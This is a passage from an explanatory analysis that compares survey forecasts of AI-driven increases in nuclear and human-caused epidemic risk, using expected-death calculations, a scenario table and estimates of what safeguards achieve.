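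In absolute terms, the median reduction was 0.5 percentage points for experts and 0.04 for superforecasters. The experts' figure is smaller than a fifth of 5%, which would be 1 percentage point, because the median of a product needn't equal the product of the medians. For example, someone who thinks nuclear war is very unlikely can expect a large proportional reduction in the risk but only a tiny absolute one.

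### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

In 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, they estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test about failed experiments.

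Most of the experts expected this to take until at least 2030, but a test conducted alongside the study found that an OpenAI model had already matched the team in April 2025. This result doesn't establish that the yearly risk is now 1.5%, because the virology score was only one of the conditions, and good scores on such tests have turned out to be weak evidence of what novices can do in a laboratory.

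In a later survey, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after participants learned that models hadn't significantly helped novices in the Massachusetts laboratory trial. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

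They also said how they would revise their forecasts if the trial were repeated with newer models. The median would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks, against 5% without, and to 1.3% if half of those with models did. They didn't expect such results soon, predicting that 7% of novices with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. But most of them had misjudged the first trial, and these predictions could be just as far off in the other direction.

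The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large panel of experts, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That is a good reason for caution, but "can't rule out" could mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance, so it can't replace a forecast.

All the epidemic figures cover accidents and state programmes as well as private attacks. If the 1977 influenza epidemic counts, there has been one qualifying epidemic since 1945, or slightly over 1% a year. One event is too few to show that the experts' estimate of 0.3% a year is too low, since at that rate the chance of at least one such epidemic over 81 years would still be about one in five. The 1977 epidemic does suggest that laboratory accidents should account for a large part of the estimate.

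### Comparing expected deaths

Together, the two studies allow a rough comparison. A 5% chance of at least 10 million nuclear deaths over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045 comes to at least 24,000 expected deaths a year. That figure covers all nuclear risk, whether or not AI is involved. For epidemics, a rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, all due to AI.

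The share by which AI would have to raise nuclear risk to add as many deaths is

$$s = \frac{\Delta p \times D_e}{p_n D_n / T} = \frac{0.012 \times 100{,}000}{0.05 \times 10{,}000{,}000 / 21} \approx 0.05$$

where $\Delta p$ is the added yearly chance of an epidemic, $D_e$ its deaths, $p_n$ the chance of a nuclear catastrophe over $T$ years, and $D_n$ its deaths. With these inputs, AI would match its effect on epidemics by making nuclear catastrophe one-twentieth more likely. With the superforecasters' 1%, it would have to make it a quarter more likely.

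By this measure, the AI moratorium in the nuclear survey would save about 2,400 lives a year using the experts' median forecast and about 190 using the superforecasters'. If those savings approximate AI's share of nuclear risk, that share is twice the epidemic figure of 1,200 using the experts' forecast and about a sixth of it using the superforecasters'. The second comparison probably understates nuclear risk relative to epidemic risk, because the superforecasters might well have given lower epidemic figures too.

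Both death tolls are minimums, and an epidemic can exceed its minimum by a much larger factor. If nine out of ten such epidemics killed 200,000 people and the tenth killed 20 million, which is within the range of estimates for Covid-19, the average would be about 2.2 million. A nuclear war could also kill far more than 10 million people, but a toll a thousand times larger would exceed the world's population.

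| Inputs | Nuclear deaths a year, total | Epidemic deaths a year added by AI | Rise in nuclear risk needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' medians, minimum tolls | 24,000 | 1,200 | 5% |
| Nuclear chance of 1% instead of 5% | 4,800 | 1,200 | 25% |
| Epidemic chance rises only to 0.7% | 24,000 | 400 | 2% |
| Average epidemic kills 2 million | 24,000 | 24,000 | 100% |
| Average nuclear catastrophe kills 100 million | 240,000 | 1,200 | 0.5% |
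| Both of the higher averages | 240,000 | 24,000 | 10% |

If AI raised nuclear risk by 10% (an invented figure), the experts' median estimates imply that it would add 2,400 deaths a year, twice as many as it would add through epidemics. The ranking reverses if the average epidemic kills more than 200,000 people, which is double the minimum, or if the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 is below 2.5% instead of 5%, and few people would claim to know either number that precisely.

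The comparison also omits conventional wars, smaller nuclear wars and repression, so it covers only part of what governments might do. The epidemic estimate, on the other hand, includes accidents, which aren't conflict, and many epidemics that would kill fewer than a million people. If private attackers caused only half of the added epidemic risk, their share would fall to 600 deaths a year.

### The same threshold for both

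The 2022 tournament avoids one of these problems because it used the same threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Specialists put the probability at 8% for nuclear weapons and 3% for engineered pathogens, while the superforecasters put it at 4% and 0.8%.

Nuclear risk is therefore about three to five times as high at the same threshold. The earlier comparison gave 24,000 nuclear deaths a year, 80 times the 300 epidemic deaths implied by the 0.3% risk without better models. Much of that gap probably arises because the comparison used a minimum death toll 100 times as high for nuclear weapons.

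If AI also multiplied the risk of these much worse pathogens by five, the specialists' 3% would become 15%. That 12-point increase would be larger than the whole nuclear risk. But this assumes that AI helps as much with an epidemic that kills 800 million people as with one that kills 100,000, which is doubtful if models help least with the hardest steps. Forecasters who looked ahead to 2100 had probably already allowed for AI, so multiplying by five may count part of its effect twice.

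Forecasts of safeguards give another ranking. The median expert in the nuclear survey thought that a secure crisis network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points, or about 4,000 expected deaths a year. In the 2025 study, safeguards on models together with compulsory screening of DNA orders lowered the forecast epidemic risk from 1.5% back to about 0.4%, a reduction of about 1,100 expected deaths a year. The crisis network would prevent more deaths at these minimum tolls, but the order would reverse if the average epidemic killed more than about 370,000 people and the nuclear toll stayed at its minimum.
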